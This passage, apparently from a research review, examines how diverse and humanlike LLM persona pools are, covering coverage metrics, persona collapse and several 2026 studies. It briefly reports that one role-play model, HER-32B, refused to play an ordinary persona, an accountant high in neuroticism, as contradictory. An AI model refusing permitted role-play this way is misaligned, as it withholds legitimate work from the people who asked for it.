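A coverage of 0.38 could be a perfect result or a poor one, depending on the number of items and neighbors used. Naeem and colleagues recommend 10,000 items on each side and five neighbors, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969 when both sets come from the same distribution. Few reference sets of real people are that large, but a builder with 500 respondents can draw 500 personas and use five neighbors, and the exact formula still gives about 0.97.

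The expected score is a baseline that a pool can exceed. A pool with evenly spaced members can cover more of a reference set than a random sample of the same size, because many members of the random sample are close together.

### Personas based on real shoppers

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) measures this kind of coverage for roughly 268,000 Amazon product reviewers. The researchers trained a model to turn each reviewer's choices into an embedding of their preferences. They then asked personas about selected products and embedded the answers in the same space. Some personas were grounded in a real reviewer's history, and others were free-form.

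Grounding cut one measure of the distance between the two distributions by a factor of about 30. But the grounded personas covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real preferences. They were also more alike than real people, with an average cosine similarity within groups of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. Looking at one product at a time would have hidden these problems, since the personas ranked items with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. The pattern held for two open-weight models and four product categories.

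The coverage figures are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on the number of personas relative to reviewers. With one persona per hundred reviewers, even a perfect pool would cover only about 5% of the reviewers at k = 5 and 9% at k = 10. With equal numbers, a perfect pool would cover at least 97% at k = 5, and the grounded personas would have done badly. The similarity figures are better evidence because average similarity doesn't change systematically with sample size. They support the conclusion that the personas' preferences are too similar, whatever the right coverage figure is.

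The result also doesn't show where the variety was lost. The personas' histories came from different people, so the pool itself may have been varied. The cause may be persona collapse, in which a model gives similar answers under different personas.

### Using other people as the baseline

Yang, Wenger and So (2026) avoid the baseline problem in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* by measuring how well people cover other people. They randomly split a set of human responses into a reference half and a held-out half, then measure how much of the reference half the held-out half covers and how much an equal number of model responses covers. The relative score is the model's coverage divided by the held-out half's coverage.

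Their coverage measure uses the same radius for everyone instead of a separate one for each person. The radius is the median distance from a reference response to its fifteenth nearest neighbor. A second measure, the in-boundary rate, is the share of model responses that lie within that radius of at least one human response.

Uses for a rope can illustrate both coverage and in-boundary rate. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's lasso answer matches both human lasso answers, and its swing answer matches a third, so its coverage is three out of four, or 0.75. Two of the model's three answers match a human answer, so its in-boundary rate is 0.67.

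Yang and colleagues used three tasks: 4,000 human answers to the rope question, 1,000 lists of ten words chosen to be as unrelated as possible, and 4,000 excerpts of Harry Potter fan fiction. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at a low and a high sampling temperature. "Outer" in the table below means the 30% of human responses that are least like the others:

| Task | People, all | Models, average | Best model, all | People, outer | Best model, outer |
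|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.889 | 0.352 | 0.622 | 0.674 | 0.274 |
| Unrelated words | 0.894 | 0.386 | 0.666 | 0.647 | 0.153 |
| Fan fiction | 0.885 | 0.467 | 0.553 | 0.620 | 0.256 |

Every model covered less than the held-out people on every task, and the gap was largest for unusual responses. The models' average in-boundary rates were 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for the people, so a builder who checked only whether each response was plausible would have rated the models higher. In the most extreme case, Mistral-Small-24B at low temperature had an in-boundary rate of 1.000 on the unrelated-words task but a coverage of 0.090. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage on the rope task from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.97 to 0.92.

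The size of the gap between the models and the human baseline depends on the radius. With the radius at the 25th percentile of the neighbor distances, the models reached 21% to 36% of the human baseline, depending on the task. At the 90th percentile, they reached 76% to 82%. But on average the models stayed below the human baseline at every radius and with all three embedding models that Yang and colleagues tried. When they gave each person a separate sphere with fifteen neighbors, people covered nearly 100% of other people on two of the tasks, as the formula for a perfect pool predicts. They preferred a single radius because it leaves room to see differences.

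To check what "covered" means to a reader, two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of responses without knowing where each came from. On the rope task, they judged 77% of the covered human–model pairs clearly similar in use, compared with 23% of the uncovered pairs. In fan fiction, 52% of covered pairs shared a theme, but only 32% shared a specific event, compared with 11% of uncovered pairs. Coverage of long texts therefore mostly reflects general subject matter. The same would probably be true of long system messages.

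Part of the fan fiction gap may also come from the kind of text requested, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The human texts were excerpts that people had published for other fans, whereas the models wrote complete short stories in response to a prompt. Human passages that the best model missed were more likely to contain characters from outside the series (19% against 10%) and less likely to name a familiar character (60% against 89%). Encouraging crossovers in the prompt might have narrowed the gap.

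Yang and colleagues gave the models no personas, so their figures are a baseline that a persona pool should beat. Their method would suit that test well. A builder would collect real people's answers to a set of open questions, have the model answer once per persona, and compare equal numbers of human and model answers. Combining models may not be enough. With the total number of responses held fixed, mixing all ten combinations of model and temperature beat the best single combination on only one of the three tasks, and by 0.010.

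Variety among the responses is an unreliable substitute for this comparison. Across the ten combinations, the rank correlation between mean pairwise distance and relative coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and the embedding model. Correlations based on ten points are rough, but *The Chameleon's Limit* reports a similar mismatch: reinforcement learning made simulated people more diverse without bringing their answers closer to human behavior.

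### Covering every possible answer

Paglieri and colleagues, who put reaching every type of person ahead of matching frequencies, aim at every answer a questionnaire allows. Their Persona Generators are programs that take a description of a situation and the axes on which people might differ, and return a set of personas. The researchers don't write the personas or choose among them. They search for a program that produces a wide spread:

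1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 50 questionnaires on subjects as different as Cold War anxiety and job loss from advanced AI. Each has two or three axes, such as threat and opportunity, and a five-point agreement scale. Thirty are for the search, ten for validation and ten for the final test.
2. The program writes a short outline of each of 25 personas in sequence, so that later ones can differ from earlier ones. It then expands every outline separately into a full description.
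3. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, answers every question as each persona, and the simulation clears its memory between questions. Averaging the answers on each axis turns the persona into a point.
4. Six measures score how well the points fill the space.
5. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best, modifies the program for 500 rounds.

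The six measures overlap, but each has a weakness that the others partly offset:

| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (higher is better) | Share of 10,000 random points within a set radius of a persona | Depends on the radius |
| Convex hull volume (higher) | Volume of the smallest region without dents that encloses every persona | A few extreme personas can enlarge it |
| Mean pairwise distance (higher) | Average distance between two personas | Rewards piles at opposite ends |
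| Minimum pairwise distance (higher) | Distance between the two closest personas | One near-duplicate pair determines it |
| Dispersion (lower) | Radius of the largest empty region, estimated from 10,000 random points | One gap determines it |
| KL divergence (lower) | How far the personas' distribution departs from an even one | Noisy with few personas |

Paglieri and colleagues calibrated the coverage radius on evenly spread sets of the same size as the population being scored. They found the smallest radius at which such a set covers 99% of the points and averaged it over 1,000 repetitions. The radius shrinks as the population grows, so the same pool can score lower with 100 personas than with 25.

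They compared the best program with random samples from Nemotron-Personas-USA and with a "diversity prompting" program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in a single attempt at the same goal. The results on the ten test questionnaires were:

| Measure | Evolved, 25 personas | Nemotron, 25 | Diversity prompt, 25 | Evolved, 100 personas | Nemotron, 100 | Diversity prompt, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
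| Coverage | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Convex hull volume | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 2.72 | 2.56 | 2.41 | 3.07 | 0.90 | 2.35 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 2.68 | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.15 | 3.05 | 2.57 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 10.08 | 15.13 | 11.86 | 26.82 | 35.63 | 20.73 |

The paper's comparison tables omit minimum pairwise distance, the noisiest of the six metrics. The evolved program leads on nearly all the others, but the diversity prompt has the better KL divergence at 100 personas. The paper reports no error bars because repeating the search would have cost too much, so small differences, such as 2.68 against 2.76, are weak evidence.

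The Nemotron figures at 100 personas look wrong. Drawing more personas at random from the same file shouldn't change their mean distance much, yet it falls from 2.56 at 25 personas to 0.90 at 100. The convex hull should grow on average as personas are added, but it shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08. Something other than the number of personas probably differed between the two tests. The comparison at 25 personas is safer, and there the evolved program has a moderate lead over Nemotron.

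### Optimizing the measure itself

A search may raise the score it optimizes without serving the score's purpose. Using six measures makes this harder, since producing only a few extreme personas would raise hull volume but lower coverage. The evolved personas still show some signs of the problem. If answers run from 1 to 5 on each axis, points scattered evenly at random would average about 2.1 apart on two axes and 2.6 apart on three. The evolved personas average 3.07 apart in the larger test, which suggests that they crowd toward the ends of the scales. That would also explain why their distribution is further from an even one than the diversity prompt's.

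A larger concern is that the persona descriptions contain the answers. One evolved persona, a former union electrician, describes his "AGI Threat Appraisal" as "sky-high at 0.91". The questionnaire has an axis with that name, and the program receives the axis names as input. Several other published examples also state scores on the axes. Gemma can vary its answers by following these scores, even if the descriptions don't portray distinctive people. This also makes the comparison with Nemotron uneven, because its personas came from a fixed file whose writers didn't know the axes. The diversity prompt received the same information as the evolved program, so it is the fairer comparison.

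Some of the variety carries over to situations without a questionnaire. In the car accident test, standard personas stayed polite, while two evolved personas argued until one demanded the police and a judge. Evolved personas also told a wider range of jokes, while personas from the other methods kept returning to a few stock subjects such as skeletons and atoms. The evolved program did better on embedding-based scores in both settings, though these scores are noisy for open-ended text.

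Three language models also judged 1,000 evolved personas to test whether the search had produced absurd people. They rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of the personas realistic. The rejected ones mostly had odd combinations of traits, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager. These ratings suggest that few of the personas are nonsense, but a believable description can still fit almost no real people.

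A comparison with real people gives better evidence. Paglieri and colleagues had 100 personas from each method answer the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and compared them with the answers of 1,000 real people:

| Method | Personas within the human range | Share of human answers covered | KL divergence from human answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
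| Diversity prompt | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Older generator based on life memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program covers the most human answers and comes closest to their distribution, although the search optimized only for spread. Personas from the other methods cluster so tightly around agreeable answers that spreading them out also makes them more representative. The methods with a perfect score for staying within the human range covered less of it than the evolved program did, a pattern also seen with Yang and colleagues' models.

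The table has no row for 100 real people, so the 62.9% has no direct baseline. By Naeem and colleagues' formula, 100 people drawn from the same source as the 1,000 would cover about 38% of them with k at 5 and 62% with k at 10. The evolved personas could therefore be doing about as well as real people, or better, depending on the radius. The search didn't use the real answers, but the researchers gave Gemini the Big Five Inventory as one of four examples for writing the training questionnaires, so a questionnaire unlike those four would have been a harder test. The human answers also came from people who chose to take an online personality test, so matching them isn't the same as matching the public.

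### Real people or every possible answer

Comparing a pool with a sample of real people favors combinations of traits that people actually have, and nobody has to list the ways in which people differ. But the comparison can't account for people missing from the sample. If the sample consists of product reviewers or fan fiction authors, adding other kinds of people to the pool doesn't raise its score, and adding many of them lowers its density.

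An overall coverage score also hides small groups that are in the sample. If 0.5% of respondents put religious duty above everything else, leaving out anyone like them lowers a pool's score by at most 0.005. Reporting coverage separately for unusual respondents, as Yang and colleagues did, makes such losses visible. A builder who has value scores for the respondents could also report coverage separately for each value.

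Trying to cover every possible answer gives rare and common answers equal weight, but it doesn't show whether anyone holds a given combination of views, so a pool can gain coverage from personas that match no real person. Including such personas may not matter much for training, because a model could learn something useful from obeying an unlikely but coherent instruction, but it would be a serious error when estimating public opinion.

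This approach also works only with a few axes. Even with two possible answers each, 52 survey questions give about 4.5 quadrillion combinations, and no pool could cover a meaningful share of them. Somebody therefore has to choose two or three axes, and in Paglieri and colleagues' work a language model chose them.

In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026), personas from 28 language models answered 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The personas' attitudes were much more tightly linked than those of real respondents, so one opinion was a better predictor of the rest. A pool like that could include both sides of every question and still leave out people with less predictable combinations of views, such as a churchgoer who favors strict environmental rules and distrusts the government.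 Checking one question at a time, or using axes that don't combine those subjects, would miss the problem. Comparing whole sets of answers with those of real people would reveal it if the sample is large enough to include such people.

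## Do different personas produce different behavior?

Giving a model different personas usually changes its behavior, but often by less than the persona descriptions suggest. A pool can score well on every text-based measure, yet a model may give nearly the same answer with every persona in it. Researchers call this persona collapse. To detect it, they give many personas the same questions and compare the spread of the answers with the spread among real people. This is hard because some variation in the answers is random rather than caused by the personas, and because a model can phrase the same decision in many ways.

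### A test with 1,144 personas

*The Chameleon's Limit* tests for collapse using personas built from 26 attributes, such as age, country, income, religion, hobbies, criminal record and political leaning. Each persona also has a low, neutral or high level of each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers drew 2,000 random combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept those that were only unusual. This left 1,144 personas.

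They gave these personas to eight models. Four were general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, and four had extra training for role-play. Each persona completed three tasks:

- It answered the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory on a five-point scale.
- It judged 131 moral dilemmas, also on a five-point scale.
- It wrote three introductions of itself.

The researchers had reference answers from 2,058 Americans for the personality questionnaire, but no human answers for the other two tasks.

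### Clumping, dimensions and answer options

A persona's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population of personas forms a cloud of points. The study measures coverage with Naeem and colleagues' method, which draws spheres around the points for real people. It also adds three measures of the cloud's shape.

The Hopkins statistic tests for clumping by comparing U, the total distance from randomly placed points to their nearest personas, with W, the total distance from an equal number of sampled personas to their nearest neighbors:

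H = U / (U + W)

In a clumped population, personas are close to each other but random points often fall far from any persona, so H is near 1. When the four texts on a line form two piles (0, 0, 1, 1), every text has another at distance 0, so W is 0 and H is 1. When they are evenly spread (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), neighbors are 1/3 apart and a random point is on average 1/12 from the nearest text, so H is 0.2, well below the 0.5 of a random scatter. The random points come from the region that the model's own answers occupy, so a good Hopkins score doesn't show that the answers resemble people's.

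Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the answers vary around a given point. On a line, doubling a search radius doubles the number of neighbors inside it, while on a plane it quadruples the number. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbors, the estimate is

dimension = −1 / (average of ln(r / r_k) over the first k − 1 neighbors)

Four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, give an estimated dimension of 1.27. Neighbors at 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, as on a plane, give exactly twice that, 2.53. Estimates from so few neighbors are rough, but they distinguish a line from a plane. This measure offsets a weakness of coverage, which can be high even when the points all lie along a line. In the researchers' example, a single line that winds through the human data covers 89% of it.

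The third measure, response range, is the effective number of answer options a population uses on a question, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares. On a five-option question, it equals 5 if personas use all the options equally often and 1 if they all give the same answer. If 90% choose "3" and 10% choose "4", it is 1.22.

These are the results on the personality questionnaire:

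| Population | Coverage | Response range | Intrinsic dimension | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 3.69 | 14.4 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 2.98 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 3.02 | 5.8 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 5.1 | 0.70 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 1.36 | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 2.35 | 4.6 | 0.72 |
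| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 3.58 | 6.8 | 0.65 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 4.49 | 22.3 | 0.50 |

Seven of the eight models clumped more than people did and used fewer answer options. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, 0.80, but its answers had only half the dimension of the human answers. The human coverage of 1.00 comes from scoring the reference set against itself, so it isn't a fair target. By Naeem and colleagues' formula, 1,144 people from the same source would cover about 89% of the others at k = 5 and 99% at k = 10. Qwen3-4B may therefore be fairly close to the best possible coverage, while most of the other models are far from it.

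MiniMax-M2-Her looks good on every measure except coverage. Its answers are the most varied and least clumped, but they cover only 6% of the human neighborhoods. A model that picked answers at random would also give varied, unclumped answers that barely resemble any person's.

### What the personality answers depend on

Six of the eight models have an intrinsic dimension between 4.6 and 6.8, close to the number of personality traits that each persona specifies. This is probably because these models answer according to the persona's five trait levels, with little influence from other attributes such as job, country or history. Five traits with three levels each have 243 combinations, so a model that used only those levels would sort the 1,144 personas into at most 243 groups. The study doesn't test this directly, but this explanation would account for both the clumping and the low dimension.

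The researchers also checked whether the personas expressed their assigned trait levels. Fidelity, the rank correlation between a persona's assigned level and its score on that trait, was above 0.9 for five of the eight models. In all five, however, the average gap between "high" and "low" personas was more than 7 standard deviations, and for Qwen3-32B it was 13.7. The researchers note that personality differences between human groups, such as men and women, are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations, and that psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge".

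That comparison is too strict, because people chosen for being high or low on a trait will differ a lot on it. If real scores followed a bell curve and a researcher sorted people into equal thirds, the correlation between third and score would be 0.94, and the top third would be about 4.1 standard deviations above the bottom third. Qwen3-32B also has a fidelity of 0.94, but its gap is more than three times as large. So the models do exaggerate, and high fidelity does not require them to.

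The size of the gap also shows that personas with the same assigned level answered almost identically. Scores run from 1 to 5, so two groups can differ by at most 4 points. A gap of 13.7 standard deviations is possible only if the standard deviation within each group is below 0.3 points.

MiniMax-M2-Her had a low fidelity of 0.41 and a gap of only 1.1, but its answers were the least like people's. Turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning barely changed its results.

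### Adding more personas

The researchers tested whether a larger pool would help by drawing samples of 50 to 1,100 personas, with five draws at each size. Coverage and intrinsic dimension rose slowly with sample size and stayed far below the human values, and the Hopkins statistic moved further from 0.5. They conclude that collapse is a property of the model and that supplying more personas, as Persona Hub does, will not fix it.

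The test stopped at 1,100 personas, all from one source, so applying its result to a billion personas is an extrapolation. Over the same range, with k at 5, a sample of real people would go from covering about 11% of the reference set to 88%. The models' coverage grew more slowly because their new personas mostly repeated answers that earlier ones had given.

Part of the gap with people may come from the personas themselves. Randomly combining attributes produces a different population from the American respondents, so even a perfect simulation of these personas wouldn't match the reference set. The researchers consider their US-only reference conservative because a worldwide one would be harder to cover. But it could also make coverage harder, because accurate answers from a Nigerian or French persona might fall outside the American range and add nothing to coverage. When the researchers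 gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real respondents, its answers still formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional t-SNE map. That suggests the personas explain only part of the problem, though t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters.

The study mostly covers open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and includes no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also omits base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, so it can't show how much of the collapse comes from assistant training.

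### Varied answers that don't depend on the persona

How much a model's answers varied depended on the task, so a test with only one task would have ranked CoSER-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B wrongly. CoSER-Llama-8B had the narrowest response range on the personality questionnaire (1.36), where 83.7% of its answers were "3", but the widest on the moral dilemmas (4.27). Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality questionnaire, but its response range on the dilemmas was only 1.20, and it gave every persona the same answer on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

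A wide response range doesn't show that the personas caused the variation. Suppose 40 of 100 personas choose option A and 60 choose option B, giving a response range of 1.92. If the same 40 personas chose A every time, the personas would explain the split completely. If every persona chose A at random 40% of the time, the personas would explain none of it, but the response range would be the same.

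The personas' politics had almost no detectable effect on their moral answers. The personas fell into four political groups, which explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance in answers, depending on the model. Dividing the 1,144 personas into four groups at random would explain about 0.3%. Real people's politics might not matter much here either, since the dilemmas ask who is at fault in an everyday conflict and the prompt tells the model to judge as an impartial observer. This can't be checked without human answers.

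The self-introductions separate persona effects from randomness better, because each persona wrote three. The researchers measured seven features of the wording, such as sentiment and length, and calculated the intra-class correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from differences between personas rather than between one persona's three texts. The correlation was 0.51 for Qwen3-4B and 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her. MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions had the highest intrinsic dimension, but 83% of the variation in their wording was noise. The model often narrated actions, such as a farmer counting seedlings, and gave little information about the persona.

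Qwen3-4B was more consistent partly because it used templates. Only 57% of its opening sentences were unique, and 13.6% of its introductions shared one opening pattern. Llama-3.1-8B had more varied openings but filled the same eleven slots in the same order for every persona, from a greeting through health problems and hobbies to a closing statement of identity.

The introductions also left out some attributes far more often than others. Averaged over the models, 89% mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, compared with 57% for politics, 30% for age and 23% for social class. The researchers counted keywords, so they would miss an introduction that conveyed class through a job or neighborhood. HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It rejected an accountant with high neuroticism and low agreeableness as contradictory, although such accountants exist. Anyone adding unusual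 personas to a pool should check for refusals, since refused personas may contribute nothing to the training data.

### Training on personas

The study includes two pairs of models that show the effect of role-play training. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with added training on literary characters. The researchers made CoSER-Qwen-32B by giving Qwen3-32B similar training, to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B. HER-32B also had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better responses.

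| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | CoSER-Llama-8B | Qwen3-32B | CoSER-Qwen-32B | HER-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality: coverage | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Personality: response range | 3.36 | 1.36 | 3.23 | 2.35 | 3.58 |
| Personality: intrinsic dimension | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Moral dilemmas: response range | 2.99 | 4.27 | 1.83 | 1.95 | 3.21 |
| Moral dilemmas: intrinsic dimension | 41.8 | 45.3 | 31.7 | 28.4 | 38.5 |
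| Introductions: intrinsic dimension | 16.6 | 21.4 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| Introductions: share of variation due to persona | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The researchers conclude that training on personas narrows the population. This is clearly true of both pairs on the personality questionnaire. Reinforcement learning then restored some variety, but coverage fell further, so the new variety was less like the variety among people.

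The results on the other tasks complicate the conclusion. After training on literary characters, Llama gave more varied answers to the moral dilemmas and more varied introductions, while Qwen's answers to the dilemmas changed little. In both pairs, though, the persona accounted for less of the variation in the introductions after training, so more varied output didn't mean that the model distinguished better between personas. CoSER-Llama-8B may also have given so many neutral answers on the questionnaire because it had become worse at filling in questionnaires about itself.

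Two training pipelines, both based on fictional characters, are too few to support a general rule about persona training. Learning to speak as a character in a novel also differs from learning to serve a user with stated preferences.

### Specifying the behavior

In *PERSONAWEAVER*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) found a similar narrowing in characters written for games and simulations. They generated 100 characters for each of ten settings, such as a Texas football town and a fantastical city of green towers, with GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.5 35B. One baseline asked the model to write the characters directly, and another adapted personas from Persona Hub. Each character then rated ten moral statements on a four-point scale and answered ten casual questions, such as "What's your dream job?"

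The characters had varied jobs, homes and hobbies, but they mostly agreed with the moral statements and answered the questions helpfully. Adding an instruction to vary the characters' values and manner didn't fix this. The new descriptions included more about morality, but GPT-4o and Luna mainly gave their characters virtues such as compassion, loyalty and duty.

PersonaWeaver, built by Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, chooses a persona's behavior separately from its biography. For a given setting, a language model proposes ten kinds of attribute, such as occupation and family background, with 30 options for each. The system picks one option of each kind at random. It then adds one of eight moral positions and one of eight ways of reacting to questions, both from lists that the researchers edited by hand. The moral positions range from protecting the vulnerable to cheating whenever it is advantageous.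 A last step corrects impossible combinations but keeps unlikely ones.

This widened the range of both kinds of behavior. Characters disagreed with some of the moral statements, and some deflected questions or refused to answer them. In one example, a character asked what he does for fun describes watching birds. With a different reaction style, he says it is none of the questioner's concern.

However, the reactions that PersonaWeaver specifies include refusal, deflection and compliance, the same three categories the classifier used to score the answers. The result therefore shows mainly that the models followed an instruction in their prompt, which they did not always do. In a check of two settings, GPT-4o and Qwen clearly followed every reaction style at least 87% of the time, but Luna clearly followed deflection only 30.6% of the time and commenting on the question itself only 13.3%.

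Some of the uniformity in the baselines may also be realistic. The moral statements include "You should not steal things from other people" and "It is bad to make lies", and most people would agree with both. Qraitem and colleagues have no human answers to compare with. They also chose the eight moral positions with equal probability, so their population deliberately contains far more cheats than a real one.

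Specifying behavior also limits how many distinct behaviors a pool can contain. Eight moral positions and eight reactions give 64 combinations, so a thousand characters have at most 64 behavioral profiles, however different their biographies. Each moral position is also a fixed bundle of traits. One combines compassion and fairness with skepticism of authority, so a character can be compassionate and unfair only if another position includes both.

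### Personas that widened the output

Other experiments found clear gains from personas, and from choosing them well. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, selected sets of five personas using only the distances between the personas' embeddings. They compared several ways to choose the five:

- Random selection took them from a subset of Persona Hub.
- Coverage selection chose personas so that as much of the subset as possible lay close to one of them.
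- Dispersion selection maximized the distance between the two closest members.
- An evolutionary search had a language model write new personas in sparse regions, then applied dispersion selection.

A model, Gemma-4-31B, then worked on three creativity tasks with each set. One was the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses for an object such as a tin can. These are some of the results on that task:

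| Condition | Spread of answer embeddings | Distinct categories per valid use | Creativity score from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.42 | 0.288 | 2.72 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.331 | 2.96 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.431 | 3.10 |

The number of categories is the best evidence that the ideas changed as well as the words. Each condition produced 25 uses per object, which came from about 7 categories without personas, 8 with random personas and 11 with evolved ones. The uses became slightly less practical, with the usefulness rating falling from about 4.3 to 4.1, but 98.5% were still valid.

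A prompt asking for creative answers produced a spread of about 5.2, roughly twice that of the evolved personas, though the usefulness of the answers fell to about 3.4. Combining the prompt with the evolved personas raised the spread to 6.1. The personas therefore added some spread, but asking for the desired behavior had a larger effect, as it did with PersonaWeaver.

The gains also depended on the task. On Infinity-Chat, a set of open-ended questions, the Vendi Score of 50 responses, which measures the effective number of distinct ones, rose from 1.39 with no persona to 2.17 with random personas and only 2.81 with evolved ones. On a task that asks for ten unrelated nouns, random personas made almost no difference, scoring 89.15 against 89.13 with no persona.

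Moon, Cho and colleagues also tested whether a more spread-out persona set produces more spread-out answers. Across 14 ways of building the set, the correlation was 0.40 for alternative uses and 0.55 for Infinity-Chat. With so few points, the 90% confidence intervals are wide, from −0.19 to 0.78 and from 0.12 to 0.81. In a more convincing test, they kept the candidate pool and distance measure fixed and switched from coverage selection to dispersion selection. Answers became more spread out in all 12 comparisons. They conclude that the set that best represents a population need not be the one that produces the widest range of ideas.

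Some of this relationship may be superficial because the same embedding model measured both the personas and the responses. If responses mention the persona's job or interests, as many did in Kambhatla and colleagues' study, more distant personas will produce more distant responses even when the ideas are the same. The count of idea categories is less affected by this problem.

*Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both the wording of messages and whether simulated fans chose to speak. It compared ten fans with personas to ten identical fans without them, as each group posted chat messages during a concert video. The fans without personas often copied each other. In one session, all ten posted "orbits assemble" at once, repeating an example from their instructions. The fans with personas used more varied wording, as measured by Distinct-2 (the ratio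 of unique two-word sequences) and Self-BLEU.

The personas also changed how many messages each fan posted. Without personas, every fan posted about 32, the maximum possible. With them, a quiet fan devoted to one singer posted 9 on average, while an enthusiastic fan posted 32. This comparison probably understates the effect, because the researchers had set a higher sampling temperature for the fans without personas, which should have made their output more varied.

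Even here, the personas worked unevenly. A persona who speaks up only for a favorite singer kept quiet, but a newcomer whose persona included the instruction "You type rarely" posted 30.8 messages out of 32. Eight of the eleven human viewers said they couldn't clearly make out distinct individuals in the chat. Kim and colleagues didn't test the fans' opinions or judgments.

### Wording, ideas and decisions

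These studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Personas reliably change a model's wording and can broaden its ideas on open-ended tasks. The evidence that they change its judgments is much weaker, unless the persona description includes the judgment.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) distinguishes an agent's style, which is how it sounds, from its stance, which is what it recommends, disagrees with or refuses. Brennan and Cheong compared two characters running on the same model, one skeptical and wary of exploitation, the other warm and earnest. They asked both how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel and how to deal with a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. The characters sounded very different, but of the 14 pieces of advice the researchers identified, 8 came from both characters, including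 all the main recommendations. Another 4 came only from the skeptical character, such as collecting evidence before going to a manager, and 2 came only from the earnest one.

An embedding-based score would probably rate these answers as varied, although a user would end up doing much the same thing whichever answer they followed. The differences fit the persona, so the persona had some effect on the content. Brennan and Cheong present the comparison as an illustration. They ran each prompt once, in a single long conversation, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

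Paglieri and colleagues' car accident example showed that personas with stated positions on an issue can lead to different conduct, but most pools consist of jobs, hobbies and biographies. The distance between such personas is a poor guide to differences in their choices, even when measured inside the model. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as they played about 2,000 personas, most of them from Persona Hub. For a given persona, they picked one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently, then checked which was closer in the model's internal representation. When they defined behavior by multiple-choice answers alone, straight-line distance identified the similar persona 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own measure, which follows the curved shape of the persona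 data, reached 64% to 65%. These were easy cases, because the similar persona came from the closest 5% in behavior and the different one from the farthest 20%.

A builder can test whether a pool's personas make different choices by writing questions with a few fixed options, such as whether to take a promotion or stay near a sick parent, and having a model answer each question several times with each persona. The share of variation that comes from the persona measures how much the pool affects the decision, and the variation among one persona's repeated answers measures noise. The builder should leave out questions that everyone would answer the same way, as Xu and colleagues did when they dropped questions with too little variation. This filtering makes the test more sensitive, but the result then describes contested questions and not the model's behavior in general.

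When a model acts instead of answering questions, its builder can compare what it does under each persona. Brennan and Cheong did this when designing an archive assistant with six personas, each with its own rules for searching about 6,900 documents. They set out to check how much overlap there is between the documents different personas retrieve for the same query, because personas that find the same documents differ only in how they describe them. They also replaced some of the original personas after noticing that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably search for the same things.

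## Does diversity in training data predict how well the trained model performs?

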